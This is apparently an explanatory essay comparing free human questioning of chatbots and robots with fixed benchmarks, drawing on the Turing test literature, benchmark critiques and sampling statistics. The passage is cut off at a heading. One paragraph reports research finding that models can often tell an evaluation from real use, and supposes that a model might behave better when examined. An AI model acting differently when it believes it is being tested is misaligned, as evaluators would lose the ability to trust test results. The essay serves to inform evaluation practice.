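# Open-ended human probing and fixed benchmarks as tests of robots and chatbots

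## Free questioning, fixed benchmarks and brittleness

Open-ended probing and fixed benchmarks are two ways to find out what a chatbot or robot can do. In open-ended probing, a person chooses what to ask the system or have it do, and can follow up on its responses. A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks, conditions and scoring rules that its makers choose in advance and apply in the same way to every system. Free questioning has the longer history in artificial intelligence. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a questioner exchange written messages with a hidden computer and a hidden person and try to tell which was which. Developers now rely far more on benchmarks, which produce scores that other people can check.

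The two methods often seem to disagree. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 people about how they judge language models, and 86 percent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from sites such as X and Reddit, nearly half of them AI specialists, and they reported impressions rather than measurements. Still, the complaint is common enough to need explaining, starting with how people build a benchmark.

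### How a benchmark works

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is usually a language model that its developer has set up for conversation. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to test how much such models know. One high-school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The right answer is 100 − 25 + 1, or 76, because the list includes both 25 and 100, and forgetting to add the 1 gives 75.

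A script gives the model each question after up to five solved examples and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The model assigns each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of coming next, and the script takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. No one asks for or reads an explanation. The score is the percentage of correct choices, so random guessing averages 25 percent. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) cites an average of 84 percent for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which is close to the 89.8 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. When the leading models all score near the top, a test of this kind can no longer show which is better.

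A robot's policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. One example is CogACT2, which Liang, Luo and colleagues built at Microsoft Research Asia and partner universities (*CogACT2*, 2026). By default it takes four images (the current views from a main camera and two wrist cameras, and the main camera's view from one second earlier) and an instruction such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". It then outputs a sequence of 30 steps, each of which specifies the gripper's position, its orientation and how far it should open.

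That sentence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed for robot arms. Each task has a written instruction, a starting layout of objects, and a goal expressed as a logical condition. For the soup task, the natural condition is In(A, B), where A is the can and B is the basket. The simulator ends a run as soon as the condition is true, and the run fails if it uses up its allotted steps first. Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control, and developers normally train their policies on these before the test. The score is the percentage of successful runs. In *ThinkWAM* (2026), the policy under test reached 100 percent on the soup task, and CogACT2 averages 99.4 percent over the 40 tasks in common use.

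### What fixing the items buys and what it leaves out

Fixed items make comparison possible. Because other teams had run the same 40 tasks, Liang and colleagues could compare CogACT2 with eighteen rival systems without running those systems themselves; the averages ranged from 96.9 to 99.4 percent. Fixed items also allow repetition. On a harder variant of the benchmark, the same researchers ran their policy five times, and its average varied by only about 0.2 of a percentage point, so a reader can distinguish a real one-point gain from chance variation. However, when Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, they found that only 16 percent had used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

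A benchmark needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Any link between these parts can be weak, and their example is AIME, a mathematics exam that people sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence of ability on problems with awkward numbers. Only 53.4 percent of the articles in the review offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

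Benchmarks can also suffer from contamination, which is the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. If a developer's web data includes practice questions and answers for a medical exam, and the same questions later appear in a benchmark, the model may score well from memory. MMLU was open to this from the start because the students who compiled it took the questions from free online sources. The risk remains, since 38.2 percent of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. LIBERO raises a similar problem even without a leak. Policies are usually trained on demonstrations of the same tasks used in the test, so a score of 99 percent measures performance on tasks they have already practiced.

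A small change to the scene can show how much of such a score comes from rehearsal. A system is brittle if it fails after a small change in the input that would not trouble a person who can do the original task. In one version of the tasks in LIBERO-Pro, the harder variant, the objects start in different places that are still within the arm's reach. CogACT2's success rate then drops from 99.4 to 32.7 percent. When the testers instead reword the instruction but keep its meaning, the rate is 98.9 percent. Calling a system brittle is therefore not very informative without naming the change that makes it fail.

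Fixed benchmarks also leave out the user. Chang and colleagues gave 396 MMLU questions to paid participants, who had to chat with a model before they answered. Their accuracy differed by an average of 21 percentage points from the model's own score when it answered with only a letter. Letting the model answer in its own words cut the difference to 10 points. Some participants lowered accuracy by leaving out parts of the question, and some raised it by catching the model's mistakes. GPT-4o's lead over a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, shrank from 25 points to fewer than 10 when people were involved. Both models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, so the exact gaps are out of date, but a letter-only score still omits the user's influence, whatever the model.

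### Three features of open-ended probing

A person who probes a system freely does three things that no benchmark script does: they choose the input, can adapt the next input to the last answer, and judge the result themselves. Many real tests include only one or two of these.

A reporter with an afternoon and a robot has all three. They can ask for a chore, ask for an easier one after seeing the gripper slip, and decide for themselves what counts as a clean kitchen. In October 2025 Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried out Neo, a household humanoid that the company 1X was offering for $20,000. According to DroneXL (2025), it took Neo more than a minute to fetch a water bottle from a refrigerator and five minutes to load a few glasses and dishes into a dishwasher. A fixed test made up of those chores might well have recorded two slow successes. The more important fact, which Fortune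 (2025) also noted, was that Neo did none of the tasks autonomously: a human operator was steering it throughout. A checklist of chores has no line for that unless its author thought of it beforehand. (1X was open about the operators, so this was hardly detective work, and the session said next to nothing about what the robot's own policy could do.)

Informal testing of chatbots often involves no follow-up questions. Itzhak and colleagues study what users call vibe-testing, which they define as adapting both what one tests and how one judges the output. In their survey, 82 percent of respondents had done it. Some of these users keep favourite prompts and paste them into each new model. They choose the questions and judge the answers, but they need not follow up on them.

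Crowd-sourced rankings keep most of the freedom of open-ended questioning. A visitor types a question of their own, two unnamed systems reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The visitor can often continue the conversation before voting. Each vote is a pairwise comparison, a judgement of which of two systems did better on the same task. The organisers limit how visitors can judge by making everyone choose from the same few verdicts.

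Scripted perturbations, at the far end from free questioning, are controlled changes to one feature of a test, such as an object's position or the wording of an instruction. In LIBERO-Pro, a program moves the objects and the usual goal check scores the run, and no person chooses, adapts or judges anything during the test. CogACT2's score still fell from 99.4 to 32.7 percent under this procedure. So a test can expose brittleness without a free questioner, at least once somebody has thought of the change to try.

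People can test a system with adversarial questions or novel situations, which are easy to confuse. An adversarial question is one that the questioner chooses because they expect the system to get it wrong. For example, a tester might ask a travel assistant for the driving route from San Diego to Honolulu, expecting it to invent one. A novel situation is a task or setting unlike those the system was trained or tested on. It can arise without any intent to make the system fail, as when the owner of a robot that has only ever packed groceries on a tabletop asks it to clean up after a child's birthday party. Whether a situation is novel depends on the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect, so a questioner may think a test is new when the training data contains many examples like it.

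### Three separate questions

Arguments about free probing tend to mix up three different questions: whether people can tell a system from a human, whether someone can make it fail, and whether it fails in ordinary use.

In the Turing test, an interrogator questions hidden parties and tries to tell the chatbot from the human. Whether the interrogator succeeds is only loosely connected with whether the chatbot answers badly. A chatbot may give itself away by answering a hard sum instantly and correctly, or it may pass for human despite getting a riddle wrong, since people get riddles wrong too.

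A determined questioner might make a system fail within minutes, and one good example is enough to show that someone can. Estimating how often the system fails in ordinary use requires a sample of ordinary uses. If a chatbot goes wrong in one everyday conversation in a hundred, a person who holds thirty unrelated conversations with it has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of seeing at least one failure.

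NIST (2025), the US standards institute, tested AI applications in three ways in a pilot evaluation. Model testing used preset prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for something like its normal purpose, such as planning a trip or a meal. Annotators then rated the conversations for risk on a scale where 10 is worst. One travel planner scored 0.72 on the preset prompts, 3.52 under red teaming and 3.06 in field testing, so the preset prompts alone would have made it look far safer than it was in use. A meal planner scored worst on the preset prompts, with 6.30, compared with 3.74 under red teaming and 3.56 in field testing. The prompts may explain some of this, since there were only eight for meals, and they included a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a request for hamburgers as raw as possible. The three kinds of test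 were also not rated on exactly the same qualities, so small differences mean little. But the gap in the meal planner's scores is large, and it is evidence against assuming that free questioning is always a harsher test than preset questions.

There is almost no evidence yet about household robots in ordinary use. In August 2026, the CBS News report *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* described startups that were only beginning to test their humanoids for home use, and the experts CBS News consulted expected wider adoption to take years.

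Views on how to test what robots and chatbots can do fall roughly into three groups. Some people hold that a short, unscripted examination by a capable questioner, on any topic, is hard to fake and quickly exposes serious weaknesses. Others prefer fixed, repeatable tests, arguing that a failure means little until other people can reproduce it under the same conditions and measure how often it occurs. A third group would let many people probe the systems freely under common rules and pool their verdicts, so that the result does not depend on one questioner's skill or taste.

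## The case for a short, unrestricted examination

The case for a short, unscripted examination rests on four premises. First, conversation can reach almost any subject. Second, nobody can prepare sensible answers to everything that might come up, so a system that keeps giving them must be working them out. Third, the examiner picks the questions after the builders have finished, so the builders cannot tailor the system to them. Fourth, an examiner hunting for weaknesses will tend to ask questions that expose them. If all four premises are true, a good performance over a few minutes is evidence of many abilities that the examiner had no time to test.

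### From Descartes to Turing

In 1637 the philosopher René Descartes argued that conversation would expose any machine that merely looked and moved like a person. He allowed that such a machine might utter words, and might even cry out when touched in a certain place. But it could not give an "appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes him. His second test concerned action. A machine might do some things better than any person, as a clock keeps better time, but it would fail at others. He thought that a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each kind of task, while reason is a universal instrument that serves on any occasion. Both tests measure range, so excelling at one task counts for little in either.

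Turing kept the idea and was far more hopeful about the machines. Questions and answers, he wrote in 1950, suit almost any field of human endeavour that one might want to include. His samples are a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. (His imaginary machine takes half a minute over 34,957 + 70,764 and gets it wrong by 100, as a tired person might.)

Turing compared the procedure to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has only learnt it by rote. In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate objects that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the candidate replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. A pupil who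 had memorised notes on the poem might be able to answer the question about spring. But the examiner asks about winter only because of the candidate's previous answer, and the subject changes from metre to what people find flattering.

Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these figures are part of his prediction, and anyone running the test can choose a longer conversation or a stricter pass mark. But the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) considers the freedom to ask about anything crucial, because it lets the interrogator draw on any area of human experience.

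### Dennett's quick probe

A few minutes of conversation can directly test only some of a machine's abilities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004) that winning Turing's game should still predict success at other tasks, because the test is so severe. His "quick-probe assumption" is that nothing could win the game fairly without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Failure predicts little, since a thinking machine might lose because it is bad at pretending to be human.

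Part of the case for a short, unrestricted examination is that understanding ordinary language takes a lot of knowledge. Dennett gives an example adapted from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Grammar does not settle whether "they" means the committee or the group, so a reader has to know something about committees, parades and why officials refuse permits. An unrestricted conversation is full of such sentences, and nobody can say in advance what knowledge they will require.

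Dennett explained the logic of a quick probe with a test for great cities. A city is great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles (a kind of fish dumpling) for lunch. These attractions are only signs of greatness. They work as a test because a city with all of them nearly always has hundreds of others that the visitor had no time to check. But if the chamber of commerce in Great Falls, Montana, wanted the title, it could hire some musicians, a basketball team and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. Great Falls would then pass, and a visitor who inferred that it also had a good opera house or a decent bookshop would be wrong.

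A quick probe is more reliable the harder it is to build something just to pass it. The city test is easy to pass this way because its list is short and public, and a fixed benchmark has the same weakness whenever developers know its questions or can guess their type. If an interrogator can ask about anything, the chamber of commerce has no cheaper way to pass than to build a great city.

Dennett also tested a real program. CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner wrote at Yale, played Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state under President Carter, and could answer thousands of questions about Vance's trips and meetings. Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, to see whether it could connect its records of Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher with the fact that they were women. It could answer neither yes nor no, although it handled related questions well. The question was straightforward,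 and the real Vance would have answered it at once, but it fell just outside what Kolodner had provided for. A tester who asked only about trips and dinners could have gone on for hours without finding that limit.

Dennett thought restricted tests were dangerous. Oscar Firschein's *Turing Tests* (1986), a summary for an early online AI forum, gives two conclusions from Dennett's essay: the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", and weakened versions of it "are everywhere in the air". People judge each other through brief conversation every day, usually with good results. They do the same with programs, but only within the narrow field each program was built for, and so they greatly overestimate what the programs understand. Dennett had in mind the advice-giving systems of the 1980s, including medical ones, and regarded this overconfidence as a social problem as well as a philosophical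 one.

The case for a short examination depends heavily on the condition "if well used". In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. Anyone who typed a sentence containing "father" might be asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. The program's author, Joseph Weizenbaum, had a secretary who asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Yet ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do. Supporters of free examination can accept both observations, because their claim is about people who are trying to find a program's limits, not people who want a sympathetic listener.

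In the summary to the 2004 reprint, Dennett said that people misjudge the test's difficulty by orders of magnitude and that a computer was unlikely ever to pass it. Chatbots have since passed five-minute versions, so his forecast has held up poorly. Whether the quick-probe assumption has held up any better depends on what else those chatbots can do.

### Questions that go too deep

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French argued that free questioning was even more powerful than Dennett supposed, and therefore less useful. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people have built up over a lifetime and mostly cannot explain.

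One set of questions involves rating invented names. On a scale from 0 to 10, how plausible is "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star, as the surname of an accountant in an old comedy, and as a child's name for a teddy bear? The word isn't in any dictionary, but it sounds a little like both "cuddly" and "ugly", and most people from an English-speaking culture will find it terrible for the film star and rather sweet for the bear.

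The interrogator first puts such questions to a sample of people, then asks both hidden candidates and checks whose answers are closer to the sample's. In an invented example, the people polled give average ratings of 1 for the film star, 7 for the accountant and 8 for the bear. Candidate X answers 2, 6 and 9, and candidate Y answers 5 every time. X is off by 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points and Y by 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so the interrogator picks X as the human. Three questions are weak evidence, and French wanted fifty to a hundred.

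He also did not think that anyone could ban these questions as unfair, because Turing's own examples depend on the same sort of association, and there is no clear line between questions that depend on it and questions that don't. A decade later, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) extended the method to questions about the body. If you press your palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and try to separate the other fingertips one pair at a time, the ring fingers will not part. A person finds this out in seconds, while a machine without hands would need a detailed theory of hand muscles or a description by someone who had tried it.

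French concluded that the Turing test guarantees only human intelligence of a particular culture. He imagined islanders who had never seen anything fly except seagulls and who certified a machine as able to fly only if its radar trace was indistinguishable from a seagull's. Any machine that passed could certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and jet aircraft would all fail. The parable shows that a machine may fail to pass for human for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but it does not refute Turing, who claimed only that passing was sufficient for intelligence.

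The argument has lost some of its force against present chatbots. French pictured programmers entering associations by hand, an endless task, but language models acquire them from enormous amounts of text written by people who have had the relevant experiences. The Flugly questions have also been in print since 1990, so a model's training data may well include the right answers and French's explanation of them. His criticism matters mainly to someone trying to tell a machine from a person. An examiner who wants to know what a system can do can omit such questions, since a chatbot that answers them strangely may still fill in a tax return correctly.

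### A table of every conversation

Philosophers have a more radical objection to the premise that nobody can prepare an answer to everything. Block asked readers to imagine a machine whose programmers have done so for a conversation of up to an hour. They store one sensible reply, perhaps the one Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would have given, to everything an interrogator might type first, then to everything that might come next, and so on to the end of the hour. During the test, the machine only looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would pass as often as Aunt Bertha would, but *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006) reports that Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If such a machine is even possible, sensible conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence.

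In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) examined what a lookup table would have to contain to pass the test. It would need timings as well as words, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge could identify a machine that answered both at the same speed. The test would also need a fixed time limit and judges who could not compare notes, since two judges who typed the same things would get the same replies.

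McDermott's main answer is that the table could be made from an intelligent program. If scientists one day wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and we were willing to call it intelligent, another program could run it on every possible input for an hour's conversation and store the outputs. Programmers often do this on a small scale, computing results in advance to save time later. The finished table would be an optimised version of the mind model, and McDermott sees no reason to call the model intelligent but not the table. Anyone who doubts that a program could model a mind will reject his starting point. A reader who accepts it could still reply that the thinking took place while the table was being filled and that the lookup only replays it, but Block can no longer treat it as obvious that the machine is as stupid as a toaster.

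A more practical difficulty is the table's size. The table needs one reply for each thing the interrogator might have typed so far, so only the interrogator's words count. English carries about five bits of information per word, so predicting the next word is roughly as hard as guessing among 2⁵ = 32 equally likely words. There are therefore about 32ⁿ possible inputs of n words.

- Ten words give 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵ entries.
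- Twenty words give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a single bit per entry, which is far too little for a reply, the table would fill about 16 quadrillion ten-terabyte drives.
- Eighty words give about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Shieber puts the information capacity of the universe at no more than about 10¹²⁰ bits.

At 200 words a minute, a person speaks eighty words in 24 seconds. To be safe, Shieber multiplied the capacity of the universe by another 10⁸⁰, but the limit rose only to about 140 words, which is still less than a minute of speech. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues more generally that a finite table would work in principle, so no theorem about what computers can compute rules out passing. For Aaronson, the important question is whether the resources a system needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's do, or at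 some manageable rate.

### The examination as an interactive proof

Shieber combined this limit with the interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another that it has some knowledge or ability by answering a series of partly random questions. The questioner can calculate the chance of error and reduce it by asking more questions, but never reaches the certainty of a deductive proof.

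To apply this idea to conversation, suppose we credit a system with a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. An examiner picks some of these at random and passes the system only if it responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. By Shieber's formula, the chance that a system below the one-half mark passes a test of 1,000 conversations is about 1 in 10²⁷. Far fewer conversations are enough for everyday purposes. A system right at the one-half mark has about a 1 in 380 chance of responding sensibly in 23 or more out of 30, and thirty one-minute conversations take half an hour. If the system passes, the size calculation rules out a complete table as the explanation. Shieber concedes Block's point as a matter of logic but argues that it makes no practical difference.

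His longer paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares intelligence to fluency in a language. If a man called Pietro conversed in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to suggest that he was only faking fluency. People who approve of the Turing test view intelligence the same way.

The proof is impressive, but it covers less than it seems to. It requires conversations picked at random from all possible ones, whereas real examiners ask whatever occurs to them. Many people think of similar questions, so a developer with records of earlier chats can prepare for the common ones. The proof also rules out only a complete table, not a system that has memorised a great deal and generalises moderately well from it, which is closer to what critics suspect of language models. And the pass mark is low enough that a system could easily pass while going badly wrong in one conversation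 in a hundred, a rate many users would find alarming. Half an hour of free questioning can establish that a system is generally competent, but not that it is reliable.

Shieber himself noted that a Turing test is also limited because, like other interactive proofs, it convinces only the person who asks the questions. Anyone who watches a recording has to wonder whether the participants arranged the exchange beforehand, a problem his field calls the "cooked demo".

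### Why supporters distrust fixed tests

The faults of benchmarks are as important to the modern case for free examination as the strengths of conversation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes several of these faults in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), including contamination, which occurs when test problems appear in a model's training data. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that it had been trained on the earlier ones. The model is now several generations old, but public tests still carry the same risk. An examiner can avoid it by making up a problem on the spot, but only if the problem really is new, and people who think they are improvising often repeat a riddle they once saw online.

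Weak construct validity, the concern behind the review by Bean and colleagues, is harder to notice because the score doesn't look suspicious. Mitchell gives the example of a 2018 neural network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Doctors often place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so the shortcut worked on the test images too. Testing on more images of the same kind would only have confirmed the good score, so someone had to suspect the ruler to find the problem.

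Tests designed for people raise a related problem. A bar exam is in effect also a quick probe, since it uses a few hundred questions to gauge a lawyer's wider knowledge. This works because human candidates have not memorised large parts of the internet, but such assumptions may fail with a language model.

A newer worry is that models can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Its score means that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83 percent of the time. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave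 differently because of it. But if a model did behave better under examination, an ordinary request would be more likely to reveal this than a benchmark with a familiar format. Free questioning doesn't automatically avoid the problem, because a stranger who opens with a riddle about a fox, a goose and a bag of grain also looks like a tester.

### Uneven abilities and the quick probe

The most serious problem for Dennett also comes from Mitchell's essay. She observes that a person's skill at one task often predicts their ability at similar tasks, but that this is not true of current AI systems. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence. A system may solve advanced mathematical problems but fail at something from elementary school, or answer a question correctly in one wording but incorrectly in another that means the same to a human reader.

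The quick-probe assumption depends on the kind of prediction she says fails. A visitor can infer what a city's bookshops are like from its orchestra because the two go together in the cities we know. An employer who has talked to an applicant about contract law for ten minutes need not check whether they can count the chairs in the room. If a system's abilities do not go together in this way, success on the topics that came up is much weaker evidence of its other abilities. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an extreme version, a "super-chatterbot" that can talk well about anything but do nothing else, so when asked for a plan, it produces one that sounds good but fails.

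Dennett's supporters can reply that uneven ability makes wide questioning more necessary. If skill in one area no longer implies skill in related areas, examiners have to check those areas too, and a narrow test is poorly suited to that. Suppose a chatbot is hopeless in one field out of ten and sound in the others. An examiner who picks a field at random and spends all twenty questions there has a 10 percent chance of finding the weakness. One who picks a field at random for each question has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰). The LessWrong post recommends something similar, with more varied versions of the Turing test in place of a single one. Descartes likewise expected machines to outdo people at some things and to be recognisable as machines by their failures at others.

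The reply supports leaving the examination unrestricted better than it supports keeping it short. If the chatbot is hopeless in only one field out of a hundred, the same twenty questions find the weakness about 18 percent of the time, so a result with no failures is weak evidence that the chatbot is competent in every field. Failures are also harder to interpret when a system is uneven, because one silly answer no longer implies that it will get similar questions wrong. For a remedy, Mitchell points instead to psychologists who study babies and animals, and who spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out the wrong explanations for a right answer. An unrestricted questioner may happen to notice the ruler in the photograph, but someone has to present the same lesion with and without the ruler to show that it made the difference.

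## The case for fixed, repeatable tests

Supporters of fixed tests think most claims about AI systems need controls like the one for the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs. A person who gets a foolish answer out of a chatbot has shown that it can fail, but not how often, why, or whether it would fail again tomorrow.

Understanding a system's failures takes repetition. To estimate how often it fails, a tester needs a sample of tasks that nobody picked for their results. To find out whether a failure lasts, they have to ask the same question several times, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. They also have to ask the next version of the model. To find the cause, they have to change one thing and keep everything else the same. People who question a system freely rarely do any of this, since they tend to move on to whatever looks interesting.

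### What a run of probes can establish

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of the tasks people care about, and a tester picks n of those tasks independently and at random. The system passes each one with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| True failure rate | 20 probes | 100 probes | 1,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
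| 1 in 10 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A fault that affects one use in a thousand matters a great deal in a product with millions of users, but someone who tries twenty things has only about a 2 percent chance of seeing it.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean run. For twenty probes, solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of twenty would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, twenty good answers in a row are compatible with a system that fails about one time in seven. Fifty clean probes lower the limit to 5.8 percent.

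For more than about thirty probes, 3/n is a good approximation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. After 300 such operations, the true complication rate could still be 1 in 100.

The upper limit that an error-free test places on the failure rate falls slowly as cases are added. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate plain English into a formal engineering language and revise their output until it obeys the language's rules. All 604 test cases ended without an error, although only 309 were right on the first attempt. Even this result shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.5 percent for the mixture of prompts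 and models tested.

A run with one failure is even less informative than a clean run. If a system fails one of twenty random probes, the exact 95 percent interval for its failure rate runs from about 1 in 800 to about 1 in 4. A system with the lower rate might be good enough for many jobs, but one with the higher rate would be useless for most.

Comparing two systems takes more trials than measuring one. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, reliably telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per robot policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, cites an example in which one policy beats another by 18 percentage points over twenty trials each, yet still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse of the two. A reporter who watches two humanoids fold three shirts each learns almost nothing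 about which is better at it.

Benchmark makers do not always run enough trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, runs each task ten times, so a success rate near 50 percent on any one task is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. Because the test is fixed, others can see the shortage and run more trials.

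### When the tester goes looking for failures

These formulas hold only if the probes are independent random picks from the situations of interest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as an average over a distribution of real environments and explicitly assumes that the testers draw their environments from it. A person hunting for weaknesses does not choose situations at random, so the formulas do not apply to what they find.

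A chatbot might fail on one ordinary question in a thousand but on half of all questions about train journeys that run past midnight. A questioner who notices an odd arrival time and asks ten more questions of the same kind will almost certainly find another failure. But the 0.1 percent failure rate doesn't apply to those ten questions, and they aren't independent, since they may all bring out the same mistake. The questioner has found a real and perhaps important fault, but can't work out from these eleven questions how often a traveller would run into it.

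A run with no failures becomes just as hard to interpret. Twenty failed attempts by an expert to break a system may well be better evidence than twenty random questions, but how much better depends on the expert's skill, which the formula leaves out. And a questioner who keeps to familiar subjects could ask a thousand questions without testing the area where the fault lies.

Selective publication adds further distortion. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot twenty unrelated questions, and it fails on one question in a thousand. Together they will see about twenty failures, and the funniest will probably end up online. If the chatbot were ten times more reliable, they would still have an 86 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. A reader who sees one absurd screenshot therefore can't tell which of the two chatbots it came from.

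Companies can also choose to show only a robot's successes. If a robot drops the plate half the time, a crew that films ten attempts has a 99.9 percent chance of recording at least one without a drop.

A report that a chatbot failed is more useful when it includes the number of attempts. "I got it to fail" could mean after two attempts or two thousand. Reporting that the chatbot first went wrong on the fortieth of a series of unrelated questions gives other people a figure they can use.

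### Old failures and new systems

A published failure can also mislead once the system that failed is out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman of New York University complained that researchers were implying that the best language systems were less capable than they were. He called this underclaiming and thought many of them did it with good intentions, as a reaction to hype.

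His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who used a simple program to add distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The added sentences fooled the systems of the time but not people. The best system in the study scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. Researchers went on citing this as a weakness of "current" systems for years, although by 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 and 69. The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, but that was less than half the earlier drop. Others could measure this improvement because Jia and Liang had left a fixed set of questions to run again.

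Bowman also sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, from 2018. The delay is understandable because careful analysis takes time, but it means that a reader who surveys such a field will compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of much older ones.

Bowman also criticizes scores on questions that people selected because a model gets them wrong. If a model makes any mistakes, a patient tester can collect them into a test on which it scores zero, but that score results from how the tester chose the questions. Similar models will do badly too, whatever their general ability. Bowman points out that this method would work even on a careful human, because many items in language datasets are matters of judgement, and a tester could pick only those on which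 this person disagrees with the majority.

He proposed that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately did not ask the same of successes. Reports of failures go out of date sooner, because developers usually keep a model's abilities in the next generation and try to remove its failures.

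The warning applies at least as strongly to reports from 2025 and 2026. It would be underclaiming to cite the gaps that Chang and colleagues measured with 2024 models as facts about the chatbots of late 2026. Joanna Stern's afternoon with the Neo humanoid doesn't show what the robot can do on its own, because a person was steering it. CogACT2's collapse when testers moved the objects is much stronger evidence, because CogACT2 is a 2026 policy with a top score on the standard tasks and the change that broke it is on record. Even so, its score after the change depends on how far the testers moved the objects, so it is not an estimate of how often the policy would succeed in a home kitchen.

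Bowman's argument isn't a reason to dismiss old failures, though. A weakness may persist through several generations of models, and the only way to find out is to run the old test on the new system.

### Competence and performance

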